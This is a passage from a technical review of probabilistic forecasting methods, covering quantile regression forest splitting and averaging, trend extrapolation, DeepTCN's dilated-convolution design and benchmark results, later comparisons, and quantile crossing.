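More data may not help much. In *Transformation Forests*, Hothorn and Zeileis (2017) fitted a quantile regression forest to 10,000 observations in which the standard deviation doubled halfway along one input, with ten irrelevant inputs included. The forest made little use of the split at that point, and its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles were poor. Elie-dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps's proof that ordinary splits are good enough does not cover this case, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs, so the whole distribution shifts with the mean and keeps its shape.

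Several kinds of forest use other splitting rules. Generalized random forests, which Athey, Tibshirani and Wager introduced in 2019, choose splits to suit the quantity being estimated. For quantiles, they sort the cases in a node into classes by which of the node's quantiles they lie between, then look for cuts that separate the classes. In the example, the volatile half has more cases in the outer classes. In simulations by Berkowitz and colleagues, the confidence interval for the 0.1 quantile included zero in 43 of 108 settings with these forests, and the forecasts were often too low. These simulations are a weak test of the splitting rule because the spread never changed and the forests used default settings.

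The transformation forests of Hothorn and Zeileis fit a smooth distribution to all cases in a node and test whether any input explains how individual cases deviate from it. With a normal distribution, one measure of deviation is a case's squared distance from the mean divided by the variance, minus one. In the example, this averages −0.8 in the calm half and +0.8 in the volatile half, a difference that a test can easily detect. In simulations, these forests beat ordinary ones when the spread changed independently of the mean and did about as well when only the mean changed.

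They also gained little when the outcome was log-normal and its mean and spread were linked. If the logarithm of the outcome has mean 0, raising its standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the outcome's mean from 1.6 to 7.4, so ordinary splits detect the change. Similarly, sales and prices often vary more at higher levels, which may be why ordinary quantile forests do as well as they do.

Kanazawa (2025), in *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests*, found a remedy that works with existing software. The forest predicts the outcome $y$ together with $\cos(y/w)$ and $\sin(y/w)$ for a few values of $w$. For a normal outcome with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of the cosine is $e^{-\sigma^2/(2w^2)}$. With $w = 2$, this is 0.88 in the calm half and 0.32 in the volatile half, so a change in spread becomes a change in a mean. With 1,500 cases and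 39 irrelevant inputs, the plain forest missed the jump in $\sigma$ from 1 to 3, and the forest with the added targets recovered it. The two forests performed similarly on three real data sets (concrete, diabetes and airfoils).

Trees can also choose splits that minimise the CRPS directly. A node's CRPS, scored against its own distribution, is half the average distance between two outcomes drawn from it. In the example, the cut lowers this from 1.20 to 1.13, while the squared error stays at 5. Duchemin and Obozinski (2026), in *Efficient Distributional Regression Trees Learning Algorithms for Calibrated Non-Parametric Probabilistic Forecasts*, developed a fast method for finding such cuts and a similar one for the summed pinball loss at several levels. They trained forests of 100 trees on 1,000 cases from each of six data sets and repeated this 300 times. The table gives the mean CRPS on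 test data.

| Data set | Ordinary quantile forest | Pinball splits | CRPS splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| GPU | 104.35 | 97.15 | 94.83 |
| Turbine | 1.31 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Cycle | 4.11 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Red wine | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| White wine | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

CRPS splits reduced the error by 3% to 15% on four data sets and increased it by 8% and 11% on the wine data. Pinball splits were never worse than ordinary ones. A version that split separately for each of 19 levels, with five trees per level, was worse than the ordinary forest on all six data sets, though five trees are very few. The new forests also averaged quantiles instead of distributions, which may explain some of their advantage.

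### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

A quantile regression forest averages the distributions of its trees and then reads the quantiles off the result. The alternative is to read the quantiles off each tree and average those. Suppose half the trees put tomorrow's demand between 50 and 150 loaves and the other half between 90 and 190, with every value in the range equally likely. The 90% interval of the averaged distribution runs from 60 to 180, a width of 120 loaves. The trees' own 90% intervals are 55 to 145 and 95 to 185, and averaging their ends gives 75 to 165, a width of 90, the same as for a single tree. Averaging distributions adds the disagreement between the trees to the forecast uncertainty, which makes the interval too wide if the trees disagree mainly because they saw different random samples.

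Duchemin and Obozinski compared the two methods' 90% intervals on 100 random training sets of 1,000 cases from each data set, using CRPS splits throughout.

| Data set | Width, distributions | Width, quantiles | Coverage, distributions | Coverage, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 7.88 | 7.43 | 95% | 90% |
| GPU | 578.93 | 528.59 | 92% | 91% |
| Turbine | 7.73 | 6.44 | 96% | 93% |
| Cycle | 15.77 | 14.51 | 92% | 90% |
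| White wine | 2.49 | 2.51 | 97% | 92% |

Averaging quantiles gave coverage closer to 90% on every data set, with narrower intervals on four of the five. On the wine data, the narrower interval covers more, probably because wine scores are whole numbers. Averaging distributions gives intervals that end on whole numbers, and an outcome exactly at an endpoint counts as covered, whereas averaged quantiles usually fall between two scores. The same effect probably contributes to the 95% coverage on abalone, where the outcome is a count of rings.

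Quantile averaging can produce intervals that cover too few outcomes, because it keeps the narrow intervals of small leaves that pooling would widen. In a simulation with 600 cases, Duchemin and Obozinski averaged quantiles over 100 trees up to 13 levels deep. When the trees could split nodes with as few as five cases, the 90% intervals covered 73% of outcomes. Requiring at least ten cases for a split raised coverage to 87%.

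A correction to the splitting rule also brought it to 87%, even with the smaller nodes. The CRPS of a small node is too low because each outcome is scored against a distribution that includes it. Leaving each outcome out of its own forecast multiplies the CRPS of a node with $n$ cases by $n^2/(n-1)^2$, which is 1.78 for four cases and 1.02 for 100. Splits that create tiny nodes then rarely reduce the CRPS, so the trees stop growing on their own.

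The choice of average therefore depends on leaf size. On this evidence, averaging quantiles looks better with leaves of 10 or 20 cases. Averaging distributions is safer with the tiny leaves that some software allows by default, because disagreement between trees widens the forecast distribution, which offsets the distributions within each leaf being too narrow.

### Outcomes beyond the past range

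With either kind of averaging, no forecast quantile can exceed the largest outcome in the training data. This does little harm in a stable series with a long history, except at extreme levels, but the forecasts fail in a series with an upward trend. Suppose a new bakery's weekly sales rise by two loaves a week and reach 200 in week 50. In week 60 they are 220, but the 0.99 quantile from a forest trained on the first 50 weeks is at most 200. Every outcome after week 50 exceeds every forecast quantile. Giving the forest last week's sales as an input does not help, because 218 falls in the same leaf as 198, the largest value of that input in training.

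The usual remedy is to let a linear model carry the trend. One fits the linear model, computes its residuals (the actual outcomes minus the fitted values), and grows the quantile forest on those. The forecast is the sum of the two parts:

$$\hat Q_\tau(x)=\hat a+\hat b^{\top}x+\hat Q^{\,\mathrm{res}}_\tau(x)$$

If the line gives 220 for week 60 and past residuals ranged from −8 to 10, the forecast quantiles can reach 230. The limit now applies to the residuals, which have no trend if the line fits. The forest can also use its splits for other patterns instead of approximating a slope by steps. The gain could be large. On the turbine data, a linear quantile regression had a CRPS of 0.58, about half that of the best forest. However, the line may keep rising after sales have levelled off.

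Veldkamp, Whan and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical post-processing of wind speed forecasts using convolutional neural networks*, tested the remedy, a forest fitted to the residuals of a straight line, on wind speeds 48 hours ahead at 46 Dutch weather stations. Its CRPS was almost the same as the ordinary forest's (0.774 against 0.776), and the root mean squared error of its mean forecast was 4% lower (2.124 against 2.217). It did better at high wind speeds and worse at low ones, where a straight line fits badly because it allows negative speeds. Training an ordinary forest on extra copies of the windy days made the results worse. Wind speed has no trend, so this experiment gives little evidence about data with a trend, where the remedy should help most.

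A linear model adds little for a stable series with rare extremes. Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke's extremal random forests instead use the forest weights to fit a formula for the tail of the distribution, then use that formula to extrapolate beyond the largest observation.

### Dependent observations

In a time series, ten days in one leaf may all come from the same heatwave, and whether the outcome falls below a given value may then be correlated across those days. If the correlation is 0.5 for every pair of days, the fraction of the ten days below that value is as noisy as the fraction from about 1.8 independent days, so the quantiles will be noisier than the leaf size suggests. The estimate can still approach the truth if each leaf gathers days from more and more separate periods, but the consistency theorems do not prove this because they assume independent cases.

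Dependence between days also makes out-of-bag tuning less reliable, because the trees used to predict a held-out day were usually trained on the days next to it. Small leaves then look better than they are, because they reproduce what happened the day before or after, and the chosen forest may give intervals that are too narrow when it forecasts the next month. Berkowitz and colleagues found that out-of-bag estimates of the coverage loss were very accurate, but all their simulated cases were independent.

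The same loss can be computed on data from a separate period. Veldkamp and colleagues left at least six months between their training, validation and test data to keep the periods separate. A baker could grow forests with different settings on two years of sales and compare their coverage over the following months. Even if days are independent, the share of days with sales below a correct 0.1 quantile has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points over 90 days and 1.7 points over 300. Dependence between days usually makes it larger, so small differences in coverage are weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

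## How does DeepTCN forecast several quantiles at once, and how well did it do?

To forecast a time series with a quantile regression forest, someone has to choose which past values to use as inputs. A temporal convolutional network instead takes the recent history of the series and learns which past values to combine. The Deep Temporal Convolutional Network (DeepTCN) uses such a network to forecast several quantiles for every future step at once. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Temporal Convolutional Neural Network* and tested it on five data sets, two of them from JD.com, China's largest online retailer. Its output and training objective are much the same as those of an Amazon network that Wen, Torkkola and colleagues (2017) described in *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster*.

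### All horizons at once

Before 2017, most neural forecasters learned to predict only the next step. To forecast a week, such a network predicts Monday's sales, uses that prediction as if it were the real figure to predict Tuesday's, and so on. This recursive strategy can pass each day's error on to the next. It also works badly with quantiles. If the 0.9 quantile for Monday is 140 loaves and the network takes 140 as Monday's sales, its forecast for Tuesday assumes an unusually busy Monday. DeepAR, another Amazon network, avoids this by outputting the parameters of a distribution for Monday, drawing a random value from it, and using that value as an input for Tuesday. It repeats the whole process many times.

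Wen and colleagues' network forecasts every horizon directly from the observed past. With $K$ horizons and $Q$ quantile levels, it outputs a table of $K \times Q$ numbers. For weekly forecasts up to a year ahead at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, that is 52 × 3 = 156 numbers. Training minimises the pinball loss summed over all forecast dates $t$, horizons $k$ and levels $\tau_j$:

$$\sum_t \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{Q} \rho_{\tau_j}\big(y_{t+k},\, \hat y^{(\tau_j)}_{t+k}\big)$$

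The network's encoder condenses the history up to date $t$ into a list of numbers, $h_t$. Its decoder combines $h_t$ with what is already known about the future, such as holidays and planned promotions, and outputs the quantiles. Wen and colleagues' standard encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time and updates a memory.

Wen and colleagues also changed how the network trains. Their method, forking-sequences, attaches a copy of the decoder to every date in the series, so one pass over the series trains the network on the forecasts from all dates. The usual method cuts each series at random dates and treats each cut as one training example. With forking-sequences, the outcomes for the longer horizons are missing near the end of the training data, so the loss there includes only the shorter ones.

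Wen and colleagues ran their main test on weekly demand for about 60,000 products on Amazon. The networks trained on data from before 2016 and forecast 1 to 52 weeks ahead from each week of 2016. The researchers then changed parts of the design to see what each contributed. With a log-normal distribution as the output, the 80% interval was almost twice as wide on average. With random cuts instead of forking-sequences, the training loss was more erratic and stopped improving earlier. A recursive version was less accurate overall, and its forecasts were usually flat, but it did not fall further behind at long horizons, although they had expected it to. A version with an encoder made of dilated convolutions, called MQ-CNN, was the most accurate. They caution that its settings differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the convolutions.

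The recurrent version also did well on data from a 2014 energy forecasting competition, which scored entries on the average pinball loss over 99 quantile levels. The model's loss was 2.63 for electricity prices, against 2.72 for the winner, and 7.43 for electricity demand, against 7.45. The network learned only five levels, and the other 94 were filled in by linear interpolation. These results came three years after the competition, which made the winner easier to beat, and the margin for demand is tiny.

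### Reading the past with dilated convolutions

A convolution slides a short list of weights, the filter, along a series. DeepTCN's convolutions are causal, which means that the result for time $t$ uses no values from after $t$. They are also dilated, which means that the filter skips steps. With filter size $K$ and dilation $d$, the result is

$$s(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w(k)\, x(t - d\,k)$$

Suppose a bakery sold 100, 110, 130 and 120 loaves on the last four days. A filter with weights 0.5 and 0.5 and a dilation of 1 averages each day with the day before, which gives 105, 120 and 125 for the last three days. A filter in the next layer, with weights 1 and −1 and a dilation of 2, subtracts the result from two days earlier, which gives 125 − 105 = 20 for the last day. This is the average of the last two days minus the average of the two days before them, so it measures how fast sales are rising.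 The two layers together combine four days of sales. A real network has many filters in each layer, and training sets their weights.

Doubling the dilation from layer to layer makes the reach grow quickly. If the network has $c$ convolutions at each dilation $d_l$, the last value in the top layer depends on

$$1 + c\,(K-1)\sum_l d_l$$

past steps. The diagram in Chen and colleagues' paper shows four layers with filter size 2 and dilations 1, 2, 4 and 8, which reach 16 steps with one convolution per layer. The actual network has two convolutions in each block, so the same dilations reach 31 steps. The table gives the reach for the dilations in their experiments, assuming a filter size of 2 throughout. They state this size only for the traffic data.

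| Data | Dilations | Reach, one convolution each | Reach, two convolutions each | Input window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD.com | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 16 | 31 | 31 days |
| Electricity, traffic | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 20, 32 | 84 | 167 | 168 hours |
| Car parts | 1, 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 months |

For the JD.com data, the reach matches the input window. For the traffic data, it misses only the oldest hour, which is exactly one week before the first forecast hour. Without dilation, the same 14 convolutions would reach only 15 hours. For the car parts, the last value in the top layer does not depend on the oldest five months, which include the same season a year earlier. The network must therefore learn seasonal patterns mostly from the calendar inputs.

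Chen and colleagues tested networks of different depths on the traffic data. A network of five blocks with dilations up to 16, which by the formula covers 63 hours, had a larger error than networks of six or seven blocks. The difference between six and seven was small, and they found the same pattern in their other tests.

Each block is a residual block, which means that it computes a correction to its input instead of a completely new output. The input $x$ passes through a dilated convolution, a step that rescales the values (batch normalisation), a step that replaces negative values with zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU), a second convolution and another rescaling. The block then adds the original input to the result $F(x)$:

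$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x + F(x)\big)$$

If a block would not improve the forecast, it can learn to make $F(x)$ close to zero and pass its input on, which makes deep networks easier to train. WaveNet, the speech generator that made dilated causal convolutions popular in 2016, used gates that scale each value up or down instead of ReLU, but Chen and colleagues found that ReLU gave better accuracy in most of their tests. Convolutions also let the network process all time steps in parallel, whereas a recurrent network must process them in order.

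### Adding what is known about the future

The decoder brings in the known future inputs. Let $X_{t+\omega}$ be the inputs for a day $\omega$ steps ahead, such as its price, the day of the week and whether a promotion is planned. The decoder transforms them with a small network $R$ and adds the result to the summary of the past:

$$\delta_{t+\omega} = R(X_{t+\omega}) + h_t$$

The function $R$ consists of a layer that combines all its inputs, a rescaling, a ReLU, a second combining layer and another rescaling. Chen and colleagues modelled this design on dynamic regression, a classical method that adds the effect of outside variables to a forecast from past values.

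For identifiers such as the product, the network learns an embedding, a short list of numbers that is similar for products with similar sales patterns. This helps it forecast new products, which have no sales history. Zeros replace the missing past, and the forecast depends mostly on the product's category, brand, price and region. The network can use these because it shares one set of weights across all series, whereas a separate model for a new product would have no data to learn from. Shared training also lets the network learn the effect of JD.com's biggest shopping festival, on 11 November, from products that have been through it and apply it to products that have not.

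Because the summary $h_t$ is the same for every horizon, two future days with identical inputs $X$ would get the same quantiles, even if one were tomorrow and the other four weeks away. In practice, inputs such as the day of the year differ between the days. Wen and colleagues instead use a decoder that makes a separate summary for each horizon, which they consider always necessary because it indicates how far ahead the network is forecasting.

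A linear final layer would also make a promotion add the same number of units to a quantile forecast whether recent sales were high or low, unless $X$ itself identifies the product. Wen and colleagues' network passes the future inputs and the summary of the past together through non-linear layers, so the effect of a promotion can depend directly on recent sales. Chen and colleagues did not compare the two decoders.

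### One number per horizon and level

The final layer turns $\delta_{t+\omega}$ into one number for each quantile level. For the traffic data, the network reads 168 hours of history and forecasts the next 24 at levels 0.5 and 0.9, giving 48 numbers per series. For the JD.com data, it reads 31 days and outputs 31 × 2 = 62 numbers.

For a single future day, the training loss is the sum of the pinball losses at all $m$ levels:

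$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \rho_{\tau_j}\big(y, \hat y^{(\tau_j)}\big)$$

If the network forecasts a median of 100 loaves and a 0.9 quantile of 140, and demand turns out to be 120, the total loss is 10 + 2 = 12. Training then pushes the median forecast up and the 0.9 forecast down, and it pushes the median five times as hard.

The quantile levels share all weights except those in the final layer, so adding a level takes very little computing time. A separate network for each level would have to process the past again. However, the loss scores each level separately, so nothing in it prevents a 0.9 forecast from falling below the median. Large pretrained forecasters now train on the same kind of loss. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026), for example, uses nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

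Unlike a quantile regression forest, the network does not store past outcomes, so its forecasts can exceed the largest value in the training data. However, a network trained to forecast only the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles needs at least its final layer retrained to forecast the 0.95 quantile.

### The Gaussian alternative

Chen and colleagues also built a version that outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution for each future step. It trains on the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the distribution gives the actual outcome a high probability density:

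$$L_G = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) + \log \sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

To keep $\sigma$ positive, the network computes it as $\log(1+e^z)$, where $z$ is its raw output. Any quantile then follows from the normal distribution. For example, the 0.9 quantile is $\mu + 1.28\sigma$.

This works poorly if the real distribution has a different shape. For example, a product might sell nothing on 80% of days and 5 units on the other 20%. Its daily sales have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the normal distribution gives a median of 1 and a 0.9 quantile of 3.6, while the true values are 0 and 5. The expected pinball loss at level 0.9 is 0.54 for the forecast of 3.6 and 0.40 for the true quantile. For products that sell rarely, Chen and colleagues suggest the negative binomial distribution, which describes counts, but they tested only the normal distribution.

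### Why daily quantiles do not add up to a weekly one

A shop that restocks once a week cannot add up DeepTCN's daily quantiles to get a quantile of its weekly demand, and a forest's daily quantiles have the same limitation. The size of the error depends on how demand on different days is related.

Suppose demand on each of seven days has a normal distribution with a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20. The 0.9 quantile for each day is 125.6 loaves, and the seven daily quantiles add up to 879. The table shows the true 0.9 quantile of the weekly total for three correlations between the days.

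| Correlation between any two days | Standard deviation of the week | 0.9 quantile of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.9 | 768 |
| 0.5 | 105.8 | 836 |
| 1 | 140.0 | 879 |

The sum of the daily quantiles equals the weekly quantile only if all seven days rise and fall together. If the days are independent, weekly demand exceeds 879 about once in 3,000 weeks instead of once in ten, and the shop holds far too much stock. The daily quantiles are the same in all three rows of the table, so they cannot be used to tell which row applies.

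Chen and colleagues write that the quantile version does not work in such cases and recommend sampling from the Gaussian version. Their network, however, forecasts each day from the past alone and multiplies the daily probabilities together:

$$P(y_{t+1},\dots,y_{t+\Omega} \mid \text{past}) = \prod_{\omega=1}^{\Omega} p(y_{t+\omega} \mid \text{past})$$

This formula assumes that the days are independent once the past is known, so samples from it would give a weekly quantile of 768 in all three cases. If the true correlation were 0.5, demand would exceed 768 in about 26% of weeks instead of 10%. A surprise such as a heatwave usually affects several days in a row, so the correlation is more likely to be positive, and stock based on samples from the Gaussian version can then be too small. DeepAR captures such correlation because it uses the value drawn for Monday when it draws Tuesday's.

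Kan, Park and colleagues (2022) observe in *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* that networks that forecast all horizons directly typically do not model how the steps depend on one another. Their network instead forecasts a joint distribution for all horizons.

### Results on JD.com's data

The first JD.com data set contains 50,000 series of daily demand, covering about 6,000 electronics products in seven regions of China. The second contains daily parcel shipments from about 1,450 warehouses. The length of the series ranges from no history to several years. Chen and colleagues trained one model on data through September 2018 to forecast October, and another on data through October to forecast November, the month of the shopping festival.

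They compared DeepTCN with two models JD.com was using at the time. One was SARIMA, a classical model that forecasts each series from its own past values and seasonal pattern. The other was lightGBM, a form of boosting in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Each cell in the table gives the pinball losses at levels 0.5 and 0.9, divided by total demand.

| Data | SARIMA | lightGBM | DeepTCN, quantile | DeepTCN, Gaussian |
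|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, October | 0.377 / 0.313 | 0.366 / 0.303 | 0.328 / 0.264 | 0.349 / 0.294 |
| Demand, November | 0.385 / 0.482 | 0.392 / 0.494 | 0.349 / 0.350 | 0.360 / 0.436 |
| Shipments, October | 0.154 / 0.098 | 0.144 / 0.087 | 0.087 / 0.050 | 0.094 / 0.052 |
| Shipments, November | 0.199 / 0.158 | 0.205 / 0.136 | 0.124 / 0.080 | 0.163 / 0.109 |

The quantile version of DeepTCN had the lowest loss in every comparison. Its loss was around 40% lower than that of the better of the two existing models for shipments, and 9% to 27% lower for product demand. Except at the median for product demand, the gap between the two DeepTCN versions was larger in the festival month than in October. This fits the idea that a normal distribution describes sudden peaks badly.

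Chen and colleagues also compared point forecasts for the November shipments, using DeepTCN's 0.5 quantile as its point forecast. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the average absolute error divided by that of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier.

| Warehouses | SARIMA | lightGBM | DeepTCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.763 |
| More than two years of history | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.708 |
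| Opened in 2018 | 0.980 | 1.096 | 0.798 |

DeepTCN's advantage was about as large for new warehouses as for old ones. SARIMA cannot learn about the festival from other warehouses. LightGBM had inputs such as the city and the warehouse type, but it did worse than SARIMA on new warehouses. Most of its other inputs were averages and medians over recent weeks, which provide little information about a warehouse that has just opened.

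### Results on public data

The three public data sets are the hourly electricity use of 370 customers, the hourly occupancy of 963 motorway lanes near San Francisco, and monthly sales of 1,046 spare parts at a US car company. The models forecast electricity and traffic 24 hours ahead for the last seven days of the data, and parts sales for the last 12 months. The comparison models were three recurrent networks. DeepAR outputs the parameters of a distribution, SQF-RNN outputs a flexible curve of quantiles, and DeepState sets the parameters of a classical time-series model.

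| Model | Electricity | Traffic | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.068 / 0.033 | 0.117 / 0.090 | 0.636 / 0.543 |
| SQF-RNN | 0.066 / 0.035 | 0.119 / 0.090 | – |
| DeepState | 0.043 / 0.025 | 0.084 / 0.058 | 0.735 / 0.467 |
| DeepTCN, quantile | 0.057 / 0.029 | 0.058 / 0.040 | 0.533 / 0.462 |
| DeepTCN, Gaussian | 0.062 / 0.039 | 0.071 / 0.049 | 0.623 / 0.465 |

DeepState was clearly better than DeepTCN on electricity. Chen and colleagues trained DeepTCN for that data set only on the Decembers of three earlier years, which they assumed would be enough to forecast the last week of December 2014. DeepTCN had the lowest losses on traffic and parts, though its loss on parts at level 0.9 was only 1% below DeepState's. The quantile version of DeepTCN beat the Gaussian version in all 14 comparisons, including those on the JD.com data, by margins from under 1% to 27%.

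DeepTCN's quantile results on traffic are hard to reconcile with its point forecasts. At level 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so DeepTCN's loss of 0.058 against DeepAR's 0.117 should mean that its absolute errors were about half as large. But their MASE scores on traffic were nearly equal, at 0.438 for DeepTCN and 0.442 for DeepAR. The MASE weights the series differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A likelier explanation is that some papers double the pinball loss, while Chen and colleagues' formula does not. If DeepAR's number came from a doubled loss, the comparable figure for DeepTCN would be 0.116, and DeepState would probably be the best model on traffic. However, the same correction on electricity would raise DeepTCN's loss to 0.114, far above DeepAR's 0.068, although the two had similar point errors there too. It is therefore uncertain whether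 doubling explains the mismatch, and whether DeepTCN was the best model on traffic.

On all five data sets, Chen and colleagues also measured the test error after every pass over the training data and kept the model with the best test results, which makes the reported losses too low. This is unlikely to explain the 40% lead on shipments, but it could easily explain the 1% lead on parts. The comparison between the quantile and Gaussian versions is fairer, because both had the same advantage.

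The experiments also left much of the forecast distribution untested. The quantile version learned only the levels 0.5 and 0.9, so it had no lower quantile and no prediction interval. The tables do not include coverage or width, and a low pinball loss at level 0.9 does not show whether about 10% of outcomes exceeded the forecast. Chen and colleagues did not test a quantile regression forest either. The closest model they tested was lightGBM, which also uses trees but combines them differently.

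### Later tests

Independent tests have been less favourable. In *Leveraging Wastewater Monitoring for COVID-19 Forecasting in the US*, Fazli and Shakeri (2022) trained DeepTCN and the newer Temporal Fusion Transformer on daily COVID-19 cases in 11 US counties, forecasting ten days ahead from the previous 30. DeepTCN's mean absolute error was 25.95, against 16.00 for the transformer. In two counties that neither model had trained on, the errors were 20.98 and 10.73 respectively. DeepTCN's 90% intervals were also much wider in some counties, although Fazli and Shakeri did not report how many outcomes fell within the intervals. DeepTCN was designed to learn from thousands of series, so a dataset of eleven short ones suits it poorly.

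*Location based Probabilistic Load Forecasting of EV Charging Sites* (Ali, bin Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar convolutional network to forecast the electricity demand of car-charging sites at quantile levels 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9. The interval between the outer quantiles nominally covers 85% of outcomes. The paper compares the network with quantile forecasts from XGBoost, another form of boosted trees.

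| Site and horizon | Model | Coverage | Pinball loss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPL, 24 hours | Convolutional network | 93.6% | 2.28 | 21.55 |
| JPL, 24 hours | XGBoost | 64.7% | 1.82 | 19.58 |
| Caltech, 48 hours | Convolutional network | 84.9% | 3.47 | 37.04 |
| Caltech, 48 hours | XGBoost | 79.0% | 3.13 | 33.41 |

Ali and colleagues present the coverage as a large improvement, but at JPL their intervals contained more outcomes than they should have. At Caltech, their coverage was almost exactly right, but XGBoost still had a 10% lower loss and interval score. Its intervals missed too many outcomes, but they were narrow enough to make up for it. At a third site, Ali and colleagues adapted the network trained on JPL data with only two weeks of local data and report a coverage of 96.88%. This figure probably comes from just 32 outcomes, because it matches 31 out of 32 and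 they test on the last tenth of the data, which is about 34 hours here.

Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty (2026) ran a broader comparison in *EngressionTS*, covering 11 types of network, including a standard temporal convolutional network. They trained them to forecast 24 hours ahead with several kinds of probabilistic output, including nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 and a normal distribution. The table gives the temporal convolutional network's CRPS and the best CRPS among all 11 networks with quantile outputs.

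| Data | Convolutional, quantile | Convolutional, Gaussian | Best network, quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0.483 | 0.416 | 0.301 |
| Electricity | 0.086 | 0.084 | 0.029 |
| Traffic | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.094 |

Among the networks with quantile outputs, the convolutional one ranked seventh, eighth and seventh. Its quantile version beat its Gaussian version only on traffic, so the quantile version's consistent advantage in Chen and colleagues' experiments does not generalise. Tomar and colleagues judged the intervals against a target of 95%, and the quantile version covered 84%, 82% and 89% of outcomes. But quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9 can provide at most an 80% interval, and by that standard the coverage was slightly too high.

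The test made little use of the main strength of dilated convolutions, which is covering a long history. The networks saw only the last 24 hours of each series, plus a few selected older values, and all of them used a software library's default settings. With a longer window and some tuning, the convolutional network might have done better, but so might the others.

*Tube Loss based Deep Networks For Improving the Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) also ranked a convolutional network with quantile outputs in the middle or lower part of its wind-speed comparisons, placing it sixth, eleventh and twelfth at three sites. The low ranks partly reflect a strict rule about coverage. In San Francisco, the convolutional network ranked eleventh with 94.3% coverage and an average width of 4.91, while an almost equally good forecast from a recurrent network ranked fourth with 95.1% coverage and a width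 of 4.96.

Amazon's line of networks has done better. *MQTransformer* (2020) forecast demand for about two million products and used MQ-CNN as its baseline because MQ-CNN had already beaten the recurrent version and DeepAR on the same data. In *A Data-driven Dynamic Temporal Correlation Modeling Framework for Renewable Energy Scenario Generation* (2025), the recurrent version's CRPS was 5% lower than DeepAR's for wind power and 13% lower for solar power, and only slightly higher than that of the best new model.

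The most informative recent test is *Forking-Sequences*, by Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues (2025), most of them at Amazon. They kept Wen and colleagues' overall design and nine quantile levels, and changed only the encoder and the training method. They tested on 16 data sets from forecasting competitions, with over 100,000 series in total. With forking-sequences training, the convolutional encoder had the best median CRPS of all the encoders, including a transformer. It also beat both automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA, two strong classical methods, on 11 of the 16 data sets.

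When trained on randomly cut windows, the same convolutional network beat both classical methods on only one data set. Forking-sequences, which uses forecasts from every date in a series at each training step, lowered its CRPS by 28.6% at the median and its average coverage error by 61.5%. On hourly data from one competition, the CRPS fell from 0.159 to 0.031. Potosnak and colleagues attribute the improvement to less noise in each training step, because the step averages over many more errors than one that uses a single date per series. Larger batches of windows could also reduce the noise, but they need more computing.

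DeepTCN trains on windows, with 4,000 to 200,000 of them per data set in the original experiments. Most software libraries that offer convolutional forecasters also train on windows, so some of the weak results for convolutional networks may come from the training method and not from the architecture. Nobody in these studies trained DeepTCN with forking-sequences, so how much it would gain is unknown.

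## Why can a network's quantiles cross or cover too little?

A network such as DeepTCN has a separate output for each quantile level. Nothing forces these outputs into order, so its quantiles can cross, unlike a forest's. They can also lie too close to the centre, so that too many outcomes fall outside the intervals.

### How crossing happens

*Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the forecasts at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 95, 105 and 100. If these were forecasts of demand for loaves, demand would have a 50% chance of staying below 105 and a 90% chance of staying below 100, which is impossible because any demand below 100 is also below 105.

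Quantiles at neighbouring levels are the most likely to cross. If demand has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 loaves, the true 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles are only 7.3 loaves apart. If a network estimates each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 5 loaves, the two forecasts cross about 15% of the time. With the same errors, forecasts of the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles almost never cross, because the true values are 25.6 loaves apart. In a real network, the levels share most of their weights, so their errors tend to be similar and crossing is rarer than this.

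Crossing can still be very common. Yu, Tao and colleagues trained networks to forecast the next day's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices of 12 company shares at nine quantile levels. In 87.69% of the forecasts, at least one of the 32 pairs of neighbouring quantiles was in the wrong order. Large pretrained forecasters had much lower rates on the same data, 1.07% for Google's TimesFM and 0.04% for Amazon's Chronos-2. Quantiles never crossed in models that draw random future paths and take quantiles from the draws, for the same reason that they do not cross in forests.

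### Sorting the forecasts

The simplest remedy is to sort the numbers, which turns 95, 105 and 100 into 95, 100 and 105. To see what this does to the pinball loss, write the loss as

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\tau\,(y-q)+\max(q-y,\,0)$$

The last term does not depend on the level, so its sum stays the same when two levels swap forecasts. If the lower level $a$ has the forecast $u$ and the higher level $b$ has a smaller forecast $v$, swapping them lowers the summed loss by exactly

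$$(b-a)(u-v)$$

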